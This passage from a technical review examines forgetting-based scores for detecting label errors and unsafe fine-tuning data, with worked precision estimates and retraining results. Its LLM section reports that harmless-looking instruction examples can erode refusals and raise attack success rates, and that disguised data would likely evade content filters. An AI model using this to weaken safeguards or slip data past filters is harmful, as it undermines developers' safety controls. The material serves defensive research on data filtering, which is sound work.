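Extra epochs matter only if the network keeps making mistakes on its training data. Toneva and colleagues made mistakes more likely by altering the images during training, in part with cutout, which masks a random square of each picture. A network that has memorized a wrong label for one version of a photograph may fail to predict that label for the next version, which would count as a forgetting event. The settings that Maini and colleagues list don't include such alterations.

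The 2018 paper ranks examples that the network never learns as if they had been forgotten infinitely often. The 2022 paper describes the count as the total number of forgetting events, which would give these examples a zero. Suppose the network never learns half of the wrong labels and forgets the other half more often than any good example. With the infinite convention, the AUC is 1. With zeros, and if 60% of the good examples also have a count of zero, each never-learned error ties with those 60% and ranks below the rest. The AUC falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, although the network behaved identically. This can't explain results from runs that reached 100% accuracy, because in those the network learned every example.

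The papers also judge success differently. Toneva and colleagues emphasize the top of the list, while the 2022 paper uses AUC, which covers the whole list. Suppose 30% of the mislabeled examples rank above every correctly labeled one, and each of the rest has a 40% chance of ranking above a random correctly labeled one. The top of the list then contains only errors, but the AUC is just 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, the same as in the 2022 results for CIFAR-10. Both papers could therefore be right about that dataset, and an engineer might still use the highest forgetting counts to find a few errors to inspect.

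The MNIST result hints at another cause, which is that fitting wrong labels may make a network forget nearby good examples. If ties count as half, an AUC of 0.377 means that the good example has the higher forgetting count in at least 24.6% of pairs of one good and one mislabeled example. The network must therefore have forgotten at least that share of the good examples at least once. In the 2018 runs on unaltered MNIST, the share was at most 8.3%. The gap is consistent with this explanation, though the network and learning rate may also have differed.

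### Telling errors from complex and rare examples

A high AUC on a dataset with random errors doesn't show that a score can separate errors from other hard examples. Maini and colleagues therefore built two datasets in which they controlled what made examples hard.

To vary complexity, they mixed handwritten digits from MNIST with photographs from CIFAR-10, which served as the complex examples. They used four digits and four kinds of photograph (horses, airplanes, dogs and frogs), and paired each digit with one kind of photograph under a shared label. The digit 0 and airplanes had the same label, for instance. They then flipped 10% of the digit labels and 10% of the photograph labels.

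The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled ones, so learning time couldn't separate the two, but forgetting time separated them strongly. As the theory predicts, forgetting time hardly differed between clean photographs and clean digits, which is desirable in a filter for errors.

Rare examples were harder to set up. Maini and colleagues first tried an existing set of photographs with notes on how each object appears, in which buses seen from the front are common and buses seen from the side or rear are rare. But a view's frequency was not strongly related to how quickly the network learned it. They suspected that other kinds of difficulty were interfering, since a rare view can still be simple.

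The researchers made some groups rare artificially. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad categories with five classes in each. The category "trees", for example, consists of maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows. In each category, they kept 500 images of one class, 250 of another, and 125, 64 and 32 of the remaining three, and trained the network to predict only the broad category. They repeated the experiment 20 times, randomly choosing each time which classes to shrink and which images to keep, and averaged the results so that a class that happened to be difficult couldn't distort them.

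The network learned small groups later than large ones, but forgetting time had very little correlation with group size. If there were 32 images of palms and 500 of maples, the network learned the palms later but did not forget them much sooner.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to delete errors and keep rare examples, but the groups were not very rare. After the random split, the smallest still had about 16 members in each half, so the reference set contained other palms to reinforce the ones from the first half, as well as many other trees with the same label. The theorems and Feldman's argument concern singletons. The experiment also varied only rarity and included no planted errors alongside the small groups. It shows that forgetting time depends little on moderate differences in group size, but not that the score can separate rare examples from errors in the same dataset.

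### Errors that resemble human mistakes

In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) reviewed how researchers had tested earlier methods. They found that most had either not measured detection or had measured it only on uniformly random errors, rather than on confusions between similar classes. According to their review, neither of the papers that introduced the forgetting scores had tested them on more realistic label errors.

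Their own benchmark covers 13 methods and eight kinds of difficulty, in more than 14,000 combinations of method, data, network and settings. Most of the experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they chose because fewer than 0.5% of the original labels are wrong. They changed between 10% and 50% of the labels in three ways:

- **Uniform errors**, where every wrong class is equally likely.
- **Asymmetric errors**, where some wrong classes are more likely than others, depending on the true class.
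- **Instance errors**, which are meant to imitate human confusion, such as a 1 labelled as a 7 or a car labelled as a truck.

In principle, the chance of an instance error depends on the individual picture, so a blurry car should be at greater risk than a sharp one. The example code from Seedat and colleagues uses a simpler method, listing one or two plausible wrong labels for each class and applying them to randomly selected images. These errors are more realistic than uniform ones, but they don't concentrate on the pictures that would confuse a person.

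The methods generally detected instance errors less well than uniform ones. Seedat and colleagues ranked the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Data Maps, Data-IQ and AUM (area under the margin) did best overall. Data Maps and Data-IQ rank hard examples mainly by the average probability that the network gives to the recorded label during training, which produces the same order as cumulative confidence. AUM instead averages the margin, which is the network's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest raw score for any other label.

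The three best of the 13 methods all measure how strongly the network supports the recorded label. The forgetting count, which uses only whether the prediction was right, was also among the 13 but not in the top three. Short training may have put it at a disadvantage, because the code example trains for 20 epochs, and an example can be forgotten at most ten times in that period.

Seedat and colleagues left out second-split forgetting time because they compared only methods that work within an ordinary training run, and it needs further training on other data. The 2022 table allows an indirect comparison with the winners because it includes cumulative confidence. Forgetting time had a higher AUC than cumulative confidence on four of the five datasets, though only narrowly on two, and a lower AUC on CIFAR-10. But the planted errors in that table were all uniform, so the results don't show whether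 second-split forgetting struggles with confusion between similar classes, as the overlap argument suggests.

A good all-round result may be a bad sign for an engineer who wants to keep rare examples, because the method may flag those too. One of the eight kinds of difficulty was atypical but valid images, such as an object shifted partly out of the frame, and the same confidence-based scores were also the best at finding these. Seedat and colleagues note that atypical examples shouldn't necessarily be discarded, and that the methods don't show which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. Their main experiments plant one kind at a time, so a method can score well on both mislabelled and atypical images without having to distinguish them.

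Other realistic errors come from automatic labelling. In fields such as fraud detection, experts have too little time to label every case, so they write rules to do it. George and colleagues include datasets labelled by imperfect rules in their benchmark, alongside uniform errors. A rule makes the same mistake on every case that triggers it, so second-split forgetting would probably miss it, as with the stools labelled "table".

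Planting errors also avoids the question of what counts as an error. If an experimenter changes "cat" to "truck", the new label is wrong by construction. In real data, either of two labels might be reasonable for a blurry photograph. George and colleagues propose calling an example mislabelled if the true probability of its label, given the input, is below some threshold. Their example is an input that belongs to one class 99% of the time and to another 1%. If the recorded label is the 1% class, it could be an error or a genuine exception, and whether it counts as mislabelled depends on the threshold.

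They also point out that an error is easy to identify when it is surrounded by many examples that nearly all share a different label, but that a detector will probably fail without further assumptions when there are only a few examples and their labels differ. Randomly planted errors mostly fall outside such sparse regions, which probably makes all the scores in these experiments, including second-split forgetting, look better than they are.

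### What an AUC of 0.94 means for a real dataset

Seedat and colleagues advise using detection methods only when the share of hard examples is low, because the methods perform much worse as that share approaches half. But precision falls when errors are scarce.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the suspicion scores of good and bad examples follow two bell curves of equal width, with the centre of the bad curve d standard deviations higher. Then

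AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.94, roughly that of forgetting time on CIFAR-10, corresponds to d = 2.20. A cutoff that flags 5% of the good examples lies 1.64 standard deviations above their average. That is about 0.55 below the average of the bad examples, so the filter catches Φ(0.55), or about 71%, of the errors.

In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 10% errors, the filter flags 710 of the 1,000 bad examples and 450 of the 9,000 good ones. Its precision is 710 / 1,160, or about 61%. With 1% errors, it flags 71 of the 100 bad examples and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, and precision drops to about 13%. Deleting everything flagged would then remove about seven good examples for every bad one.

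The next table shows the same calculation for four of the CIFAR-10 results, with each AUC rounded to two decimals and again 5% of good examples flagged.

| Score | AUC | Errors caught | Precision with 10% errors | Precision with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count | 0.58 | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Cumulative accuracy, stage one | 0.90 | 57% | 56% | 10% |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.94 | 71% | 61% | 13% |
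| Joint score | 0.96 | 80% | 64% | 14% |

Better scores catch many more errors, but when 1% of the examples are errors, they barely improve precision. Even a perfect ranking would reach only about 17% at this cutoff, since the filter would still flag 495 good examples along with all 100 errors. To get higher precision, the engineer has to choose a stricter cutoff. If the filter flags only 0.5% of the good examples, an AUC of 0.94 gives a precision of about 42%, but the filter then catches only 35 of the 100 errors.

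Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly. Forgetting times are whole numbers of epochs, and the network never forgets many of the good examples, so the true figures could be better or worse. Whatever the shape of the curves, though, a larger share of the flagged examples will be good when errors are rare, so the scores are more useful for choosing what to inspect than for automatic deletion. With 1% errors, a person who checked all 566 flagged examples would find about 71 mistakes, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size.

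## Experiments with unsafe text planted in fine-tuning data

A developer wouldn't want a chatbot to imitate an abusive reply in a customer-service log, even though the reply isn't a label error. Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models forget such text faster than the rest of their training data. They planted biased, toxic and harmful text in fine-tuning data, trained models on the mixture, and then trained them further on safe text. They used the difference in forgetting to build a filter called ForgetFilter, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

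Like second-split forgetting, ForgetFilter relies on a second stage of training, but its reference set consists of examples chosen because they are safe.

### From forgetting rate to filter

The forgetting rate is how far the ROUGE-1 score falls after further training on safe examples. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap between the model's output and the training answer. If the two have the same number of words, it is the share of words that match.

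Suppose the training answer to a question about packing for a trip is "Bring warm socks and gloves". After the first stage the model gives exactly this answer, so the similarity is 1. If it answers "Bring warm socks and sunscreen" after the second stage, four of the five words match and the forgetting rate is 0.2. If it instead answers "Pack thick socks and mittens", only two words match and the rate is 0.6, although the advice has hardly changed.

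The opposite problem can occur in long answers. Changing "always" to "never" in a 20-word answer reverses the advice but lowers the score by only 0.05. The forgetting rate therefore measures whether the model has lost the wording of an answer, which is only a rough guide to whether it has lost the content.

The filter works in five steps:

1. Save a copy of the aligned model, meaning one that its developer has already trained to behave safely.
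2. Train the model on the whole mixed dataset, and measure how closely its outputs match the training answers.
3. Train the same model further on safe examples only, and measure the match again.
4. Drop every example in the mixed dataset whose forgetting rate exceeds 0.1.
5. Return to the saved copy and train it on the remaining examples.

Zhao and colleagues found that safety training after custom fine-tuning makes the model worse at the task it was fine-tuned for, and that the effect of the safety training doesn't last. When they alternated between unsafe and safe data, the model became less biased during each safe phase, but the bias returned as soon as it saw unsafe data again. The model had apparently stopped producing the biased answers without losing much of what it had learned from them. These are reasons to discard the model from step 3, even though it has just had safety training.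 A model restarted from the saved copy never trains on the examples that the filter catches.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) later applied filtering to pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, by excluding text about biology that could help someone cause harm. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. It seems to be harder to teach a model material that it never learned than to bring back material that it learned and then stopped using. However, ForgetFilter only cleans the fine-tuning data, so it can't remove anything the model picked up in pretraining.

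### Detecting the planted text

The main experiments used LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. Zhao and colleagues also tried several sizes of GPT-2, an older and smaller model family. The mixed dataset had 5,000 examples and the safe set had 7,000, so there was more trusted data than data to clean. The unsafe examples came from separate datasets for bias, toxicity and harmfulness, and made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the mixture.

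The table shows F1 scores for finding the unsafe examples, rescaled here to be out of 100. The first row, included for comparison, is a filter that flags the entire dataset. Its recall is perfect and its precision equals p, the fraction of examples that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p / (p + 1) before rescaling.

| Filter | F1 with 25% unsafe | F1 with 75% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 40.0 | 85.7 |
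| ForgetFilter, bias | 82.3 | 91.1 |
| ForgetFilter, toxicity | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| ForgetFilter, harmfulness | 68.7 | 73.4 |

Measured by F1, ForgetFilter is far better than flagging everything when a quarter of the data is unsafe. When half is unsafe, flagging everything scores 66.7. When three quarters is unsafe, ForgetFilter is barely better than flagging everything on toxicity and clearly worse on harmfulness, so an F1 of 73.4 at that proportion is weak evidence of a filter's quality. Flagging everything is still not preferable, since it leaves nothing to train on.

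ForgetFilter's scores rise with the unsafe share, which could give the impression that it works better on dirtier data. But F1 rises even if the filter doesn't improve at all. Suppose a filter always catches a share r of the unsafe examples and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. Then

F1 = 2pr / (pr + (1 − p)f + p).

As p grows, precision rises while recall stays at r. For each type of harm, one pair of r and f values reproduces both published scores. The next table gives these values and the precision they imply.

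| Type of harm | Unsafe examples caught (r) | Good examples flagged (f) | Precision with 25% unsafe | Precision with 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 86% | 8% | 79% | 10% |
| Toxicity | 77% | 4% | 86% | 16% |
| Harmfulness | 59% | 4% | 83% | 13% |

These are estimates, not published measurements. Two unknowns can often be fitted to two scores, so the fit doesn't prove that the filter behaved the same way in both mixtures. For instance, if the data contains few unsafe examples, the model might learn them less well and then have less to forget. But the estimates show that F1 could have risen without any improvement in detection.

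For a rough comparison with the image experiments, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.96 for bias and toxicity and 0.92 for harmfulness under the bell-curve model used for the CIFAR-10 results. These are close to the 0.94 of second-split forgetting time on CIFAR-10. If only 1% of the data were unsafe, most flagged examples would be good ones, as with the CIFAR-10 scores.

A business that fine-tunes a model on its own conversations probably has far less than 25% unsafe data. It also has no labels for tuning the 0.1 cutoff. The right cutoff probably depends on how long the second stage lasts, because the model can forget more of everything else the longer it trains on safe text.

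### Retraining on what remains

Zhao and colleagues also carried out step 5 and measured how the retrained model behaved. LLaMA-7B had a toxicity score of 0.45 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data and 0.11 when they first removed the flagged examples. Filtering also lowered its bias score from 0.57 to 0.08. It did not lower the model's score on question answering, the ordinary task that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

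Zhao and colleagues compared ForgetFilter with moral self-correction, which prompts the model to avoid unsafe answers. They report a toxicity score 62% lower with ForgetFilter, which implies a score of about 0.29 for self-correction. ForgetFilter also did better than replay, which mixes safe examples into the custom data without removing anything.

The improvement is large given how much the filter misses. On the estimates above, a dataset that is half toxic would still be about 19% toxic after filtering. The improvement may be this large because the missed examples are less harmful than the caught ones. The filter tends to keep unsafe answers that the model never learned to reproduce, because the model has little to forget. Since the model failed to learn these answers the first time, they may not influence it much when it is trained again on the filtered data. If so, detection scores understate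 the filter's usefulness. The published averages can't confirm this, because they don't separate the missed examples by how well the model learned them.

The toxicity result is less reliable because the same automatic classifier labeled the toxic training examples and scored the retrained model's outputs. If the classifier wrongly treats some harmless slang as toxic, removing that slang would count as a correct detection, and a model that stopped using it would get a lower toxicity score without being any safer. The fall from 0.45 to 0.11 is probably too large to come entirely from such mistakes, but a second classifier or human readers would have given a more independent measure.

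Such mistakes can also affect some groups of people more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested filters meant to remove harmful text from pretraining data. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented in the data. In fine-tuning, a model's question-answering score could stay stable even if the model got worse at serving a small group of customers whose messages the filter deleted.

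### When unsafe text isn't forgotten faster

Zhao and colleagues found no difference in forgetting between unsafe examples and the rest in GPT-2 Medium, which has roughly 350 million weights, about a twentieth as many as LLaMA-7B. ForgetFilter relies on this difference, so an engineer who wanted to save computation by running it on a small model would first need to check that the difference appears in that model.

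The choice of safe data also affects how well the filter works. The model forgot roughly 60% of the toxic text when the safe examples addressed toxicity, but 19% when they addressed a different type of harm, and toxic text then no longer stood out from the rest. An average of 19% is still above the cutoff of 0.1, so the filter might still flag many toxic examples, but it would also flag many good ones.

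This follows from the overlap argument. A polite reply to an angry customer conflicts with an abusive reply to a similar message, while safe examples about an unrelated harm share little with the abusive reply, so training on them mostly doesn't make the model forget it. An engineer therefore has to know which types of harm to expect and collect safe examples for each, which makes the filter least useful against problems that nobody anticipated.

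Another experiment fits the argument less well. Zhao and colleagues used toxic data instead of safe data in the second stage of training. If forgetting came only from conflict with the second-stage examples, more toxic text should have reinforced the toxic examples, but the model still forgot them more than the others.

Toxic text may simply be easy to forget. Insults and slurs vary a lot in wording, and ROUGE-1 penalizes a model that replaces one insult with another, even if its replies are as abusive as before. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) proposes a similar idea for the reverse problem, where models lose safe behaviour during later fine-tuning. It suggests that refusals are easy to overwrite because they are an unusual type of output with weak connections to everything else the model has learned.

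Fragility can't fully explain the forgetting, because the rate for toxic text was about three times as high when the safe data addressed the same harm as when it addressed a different one. Conflict with the safe data probably contributes too, and it is a good reason to suspect an example when filtering. Fragility is a poor reason because it could equally affect rare but useful examples, such as a correct answer in dialect or a technical answer full of uncommon terms.

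An extra training run might help to distinguish the causes. An engineer could train the model on safe data, train it again from the same starting point on unrelated data, and score each example by how much more the model forgets it in the first run. The score should be near zero for an unusual but correct answer and higher for an unsafe one. On the averages above, toxic text would score about 41 percentage points. The published experiments don't test this method.

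### Other filters for unsafe fine-tuning data

Filters can now detect harmful text other than toxic text. Zhao and colleagues had argued for ForgetFilter partly on the grounds that existing filters worked only on toxicity. In 2025, Anthropic reported F1 scores of 0.96 for a prompted language model and 0.94 for a much smaller classifier at recognising harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These scores aren't directly comparable with ForgetFilter's, because the data and the share of harmful text were different.

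General-purpose models can also screen fine-tuning data directly. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), researchers planted 1,500 harmful questions in fine-tuning datasets and tried several moderation tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, catching 1,108 of them, or 74%. This is higher than the 59% estimated above for ForgetFilter on harmfulness, but the data again differ and there is no matching figure for false alarms. Screening also needs no training on the suspect data, so it would be the natural first step. A forgetting-based filter would be worth adding if it caught unsafe examples that a classifier misses, but ForgetFilter's published scores don't show how many such examples it catches.

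Several later methods also look at how an example affects the model, as ForgetFilter does, but without waiting for the model to forget anything. One approach compares gradients, the changes to the weights that training on an example would cause. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first uses a moderation classifier to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious examples, which people then check. The method ranks the whole dataset by how closely each example's gradient resembles those of the confirmed unsafe examples.

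Pan and colleagues also tested their method under conditions much closer to realistic ones than a mixture that is one quarter unsafe. They hid 97 unsafe examples from one source, or 65 from another, among more than 41,000 others. (They report an unsafe share below 0.025%, but their counts give about 0.23% and 0.16%.) At a share of 0.23%, a filter with ForgetFilter's estimated rates on toxicity would discard about 23 good examples for every unsafe one. Their method improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 7.5% over the moderation classifiers and an earlier gradient method. This measure is more informative than F1 at a fixed cutoff when unsafe examples are this scarce.

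Other filters use representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that harmful examples lie far from the centre of the dataset along a particular direction, and removes the most distant ones. It needs no safe set, but rare examples could also lie far from the centre, so this method may have the same trouble with unusual good examples.

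LARF, from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), instead compares each training example with a set of harmful requests, each paired with both a harmful answer and a refusal. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and LARF makes the comparison at the layer with the most influence on refusals. To find that layer, Li, Li and colleagues strengthen or weaken each layer by 10% or 20% and count how often the model then refuses harmless questions that tend to trigger refusals. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two newer models from Meta, the most influential layer was the 13th. A training example's suspicion score is its similarity at this layer to the harmful answers minus its similarity to the refusals.

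The text planted in ForgetFilter's experiments was unsafe in itself, whereas LARF searches ordinary instruction datasets for harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 most suspicious examples in Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, rose from 3.5% to 39% on one benchmark. A random 1,000 examples raised it to 18.5%, and the 1,000 least suspicious lowered it to zero. Since examples can weaken refusals without looking unsafe, deliberately disguised data would probably get past any filter that relies on spotting visibly harmful content.

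Removing the suspicious examples had a much smaller effect than training on them alone. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of coding, medical and mathematical data, removed the 2,000 that LARF ranked as most suspicious, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. Attack success was 0 to 6 percentage points lower than with a random baseline, and performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. They conclude that filtering data can't fully prevent fine-tuning from making a model less safe.

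*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the models tested could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but had become more willing to comply with requests in general. Every helpful answer in the data may contribute a little to this, so removing any small group of bad examples may not solve the problem. Filters based on representations did best of those tested, but even with filtering, one model had an attack success rate of 60%, compared with 12.75% before any fine-tuning.

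ForgetFilter might be poorly suited to this kind of data. A helpful cooking answer doesn't contradict a refusal to help with a crime, so training on refusals may not make the model forget the cooking answer in particular. On the other hand, refusals are usually short, and training on thousands of them might make the model terse in general and cause it to forget the wording of long answers. LARF similarly tends to flag long answers. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked most suspicious for each model, more than half were point-by-point lists, compared with about 28% of the whole dataset, and their answers were much longer than average. An engineer who wants a model to write detailed instructions might need many of the examples that such a filter would remove.

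The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Li and colleagues report that LARF filtered Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, while another method, which trains a separate ranking model, took six hours on eight GPUs. Before ForgetFilter can score anything, it has to train the full model on the suspect data and then on the safe set, and generate an answer to every suspect prompt after each stage. With 5,000 suspect and 7,000 safe examples, a single pass through both sets means training on 12,000 examples before the final training begins.

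Neither Li and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues included ForgetFilter in their comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' survey groups earlier detectors by their use of loss, gradients or representations, and has no category for forgetting. A fair test would run all of these filters on the same current model, using fine-tuning data with 1% or less unsafe text and some rare but useful examples.

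## Experiments that remove the flagged examples and retrain

A filter can find most of the errors in a dataset and still make the model worse, if losing the good examples it deletes by mistake hurts the model more than removing the errors helps. To test for this, researchers delete the flagged examples, train a new model on the rest and compare its accuracy on separate test data with that of a model trained on everything. As a control, they also train a model after deleting the same number of examples at random, because training on less data usually makes a model worse whichever examples are removed. The experiment doesn't require knowing which examples are wrong, so it also works on unaltered data.

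In the earlier estimates for second-split forgetting time on CIFAR-10, the filter deletes about seven good examples for every error when 1% of the examples are errors. If the effects simply add up, deletion then helps only if the average deleted error did at least seven times as much harm as the average deleted good example did good. With 10% errors, that ratio only needs to be 0.63. Whether deletion helps therefore depends heavily on which good examples the filter flags.

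### Deleting the least and the most forgotten images

Toneva and colleagues deleted the CIFAR-10 images that ResNet18 forgot least often, whereas a filter for errors would delete those forgotten most often. They left the labels unaltered and retrained the network from scratch, with five random seeds for each amount removed. Deleting 30% of the images left accuracy about the same as with the full dataset, and deleting 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. When they deleted images at random, accuracy dropped quickly.

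The share of training examples that could be deleted without losing accuracy varied with the dataset. It was about 80% for MNIST and 50% for a version of MNIST with the pixels of every digit shuffled in the same way. For CIFAR-100, deleting all the unforgettable images, about 8% of the training set, did not reduce accuracy. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so each image probably matters more.

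Toneva and colleagues then removed one block of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time and kept the rest. Over most of the range, accuracy fell more when the network had forgotten the removed images more often. This trend partly reversed for the most forgotten images. The researchers tentatively attribute the reversal to outliers and mislabelled images that hurt the model.

So the images near the top of the ranking include some of the most useful ones in the dataset as well as mislabelled ones, and the useful ones are probably far more numerous. Seedat and colleagues relied on an estimate that fewer than 0.5% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, or fewer than 250 of the 50,000 training images. Even if all of these were in the most forgotten block, at least 95% of the block would be correctly labelled. An engineer who deleted that block to clean the data would mostly remove good images. In the version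 of CIFAR-10 with 20% changed labels, the most forgotten images were mostly errors, so deleting them would probably have helped.

Another experiment suggests why the forgotten images are so useful. Toneva and colleagues trained a network alternately on 5,000 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, switching sets every 20 epochs. Training on the forgettable images reduced accuracy on the never-forgotten ones very little, but training on the never-forgotten images reduced accuracy on the forgettable ones much more. Apparently a network can learn most of what it needs for the easy images from the hard ones, but not the reverse.

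### Support vectors, and why wrong and rare examples look alike

Toneva and colleagues compare forgettable examples to support vectors, the examples at the boundary that determine the maximum-margin solution. Deleting any other example leaves that solution unchanged. In support of the comparison, they report that when the network forgot an image, it was further from the right answer, on average, if the image was often forgotten than if it was rarely forgotten (rank correlation −0.74 between forgetting count and margin). The comparison is only an analogy, because Soudry and colleagues' result concerns linear models.

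The invented chairs from the theory section show what the analogy implies. The training data contained ordinary chairs (1, 0, 0), one iron throne (0, 1, 0) and one chair with an odd shadow (1, 0, 2) that was mislabelled "not a chair". The table gives the maximum-margin weights after deleting different examples.

| Deleted | Weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, −1) | Fits all the labels, including the wrong one |
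| One of several ordinary chairs | (1, 1, −1) | None |
| The throne | (1, 0, −1) | Can no longer recognise thrones |
| The mislabelled chair | (1, 1, 0) | Ignores the shadow, as it should |
| All the ordinary chairs | (−0.2, 1, −0.4) | Classifies ordinary chairs as "not a chair" |

The throne and the mislabelled chair are both support vectors, and deleting either one changes the model. Deleting the throne makes the model worse, while deleting the mislabelled chair improves it. An engineer can't decide which of the two to delete using a score that only detects support vectors. Any one ordinary chair is dispensable because the others do the same job, but once they are all gone, as in the last row, the one mislabelled chair determines how the model treats every ordinary chair.

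*Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) found a similar effect with real photographs. It measured how well coresets, small subsets meant to stand in for a full dataset, covered CIFAR-10. When 30% or 50% of the images were removed, a subset chosen by forgetting covered the data about as well as a random one. When more than 70% were removed, it covered the data less well than a random subset and gave worse accuracy. Subsets chosen by AUM, the margin score, had the same problem. The paper attributes this to heavy pruning, which can remove every example from the regions where easy images are most common. Toneva and colleagues' result therefore supports deleting some easy images, but not keeping only the hard ones.

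### Deleting by forgetting time or by learning time

Maini and colleagues tested removing the examples ranked most suspicious. They removed increasing numbers of CIFAR-10 images, choosing those the network forgot earliest in the second stage, those it learned last in the first stage, or random ones. They ran the experiment with and without added label errors and measured accuracy on the original test set.

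When the data contained label errors, deleting the images forgotten earliest improved accuracy, but deleting the images learned last did not. Maini and colleagues say in one place that the second method was not much better than random deletion, and in another that it did significantly worse as more images were deleted. Both descriptions could be accurate if the first deletions removed many errors and the later ones mostly removed useful images.

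This result alone doesn't show that filtering by forgetting time keeps the useful images. Forgetting time was also much better at detecting errors on CIFAR-10, so its advantage could have come entirely from finding more of them.

The results without added errors are more informative, because nearly everything a filter deletes there is a false alarm. Deleting the earliest-forgotten images still reduced accuracy less than random deletion did, an advantage that deleting the last-learned images didn't have. On this dataset, then, the good images that forgetting time flags by mistake contribute less to accuracy than average, so errors don't have to do as much harm for deletion to help. Maini and colleagues conclude that learning time and cumulative accuracy can have a good AUC as filters and still remove important examples. However, the removal results in their main text cover only learning time,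 and cumulative accuracy might do better here because it was a much better detector.

Maini and colleagues also filtered artificial images. They produced 50,000 imitations of CIFAR-10 photographs with each of two image generators, an older one called DCGAN and a newer diffusion model called DDPM, and labeled them with an existing classifier. They used real CIFAR-10 photographs for the second stage of training, so the network tended to forget generated images that conflicted with real ones. Filtering by forgetting time raised accuracy on real test photographs by up to 10 percentage points for the DCGAN images, but by less than 2 for the DDPM images. Maini and colleagues suggest that the DDPM images were already more typical of CIFAR-10, which would leave less to remove.

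Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the real photographs gave forgetting time an advantage over scores from ordinary training. ForgetFilter's improvement after retraining also depended on a trusted second set. An engineer with enough real, correctly labelled photographs for a second stage could also train the final model on them, so what matters in practice is how much filtering improves on a model trained on the real photographs, with or without the generated ones.

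### Extra training on forgotten examples

For some language tasks, the best use of forgettable examples may be to train on them more. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, studied models that learn shortcuts. One of their datasets, MNLI, has about 393,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the two sentences share many words, the first usually implies the second, so a model can do well by counting shared words. It then fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The HANS test set consists of pairs with high word overlap, on which this shortcut does no better than guessing between two answers.

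Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained simple models, including one that ignored word order, for five epochs to find training examples that contradict such shortcuts. They called an example forgettable for a model if that model forgot it at least once or never learned it. In the full dataset, word overlap averaged 0.33 for implications and 0.22 for other pairs. Among the examples forgettable for the model that ignored word order, overlap was instead lower for implications (0.26) than for other pairs (0.30).

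They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, for three epochs on all of MNLI and three more on only the forgettable examples. The table compares this with training on the forgettable examples alone and on random subsets of the same size. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the full-data figures differ slightly between the paper's two sets of runs.

| Training data for BERT | MNLI | HANS |
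|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Everything, then 63,390 random examples | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| Everything, then the simple model's 63,390 forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Only 63,390 random examples | 79.9 | 51.8 |
| Only the simple model's 63,390 forgettable examples | 68.2 | 55.4 |
| Only 17,748 random examples | 74.7 | 50.8 |
| Only BERT's own 17,748 forgettable examples | 49.6 | 37.9 |

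The extra training on forgettable examples raised accuracy on HANS by 7.6 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. In a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, it raised accuracy on a comparable shortcut test from 34.5% to 48.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.9% to 89.0%. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues note that the question dataset contains wrong labels. These may explain part of that loss, since extra training on forgettable examples repeats any errors among them.

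Training BERT only on its own forgettable examples, which make up 4.5% of MNLI, gave 37.9% accuracy on HANS. This is worse than guessing, possibly because such a small set of hard examples contains a high share of wrong labels. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues contrast this with the image results of Toneva and colleagues, who deleted much less data and kept about two thirds of CIFAR-10. The coverage results for CIFAR-10 suggest that keeping only the hardest few percent would have failed with images too.

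The remedy also depends on which simple model is used to find the forgotten examples. The examples that the model without word order forgot didn't improve BERT on three other difficult test sets. One of these sets targets a shortcut based on the second sentence alone. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues raised BERT's score on it from 76.5% to 78.0% by using the examples forgotten by a simple model that saw only the second sentence.

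### What average accuracy hides about small groups

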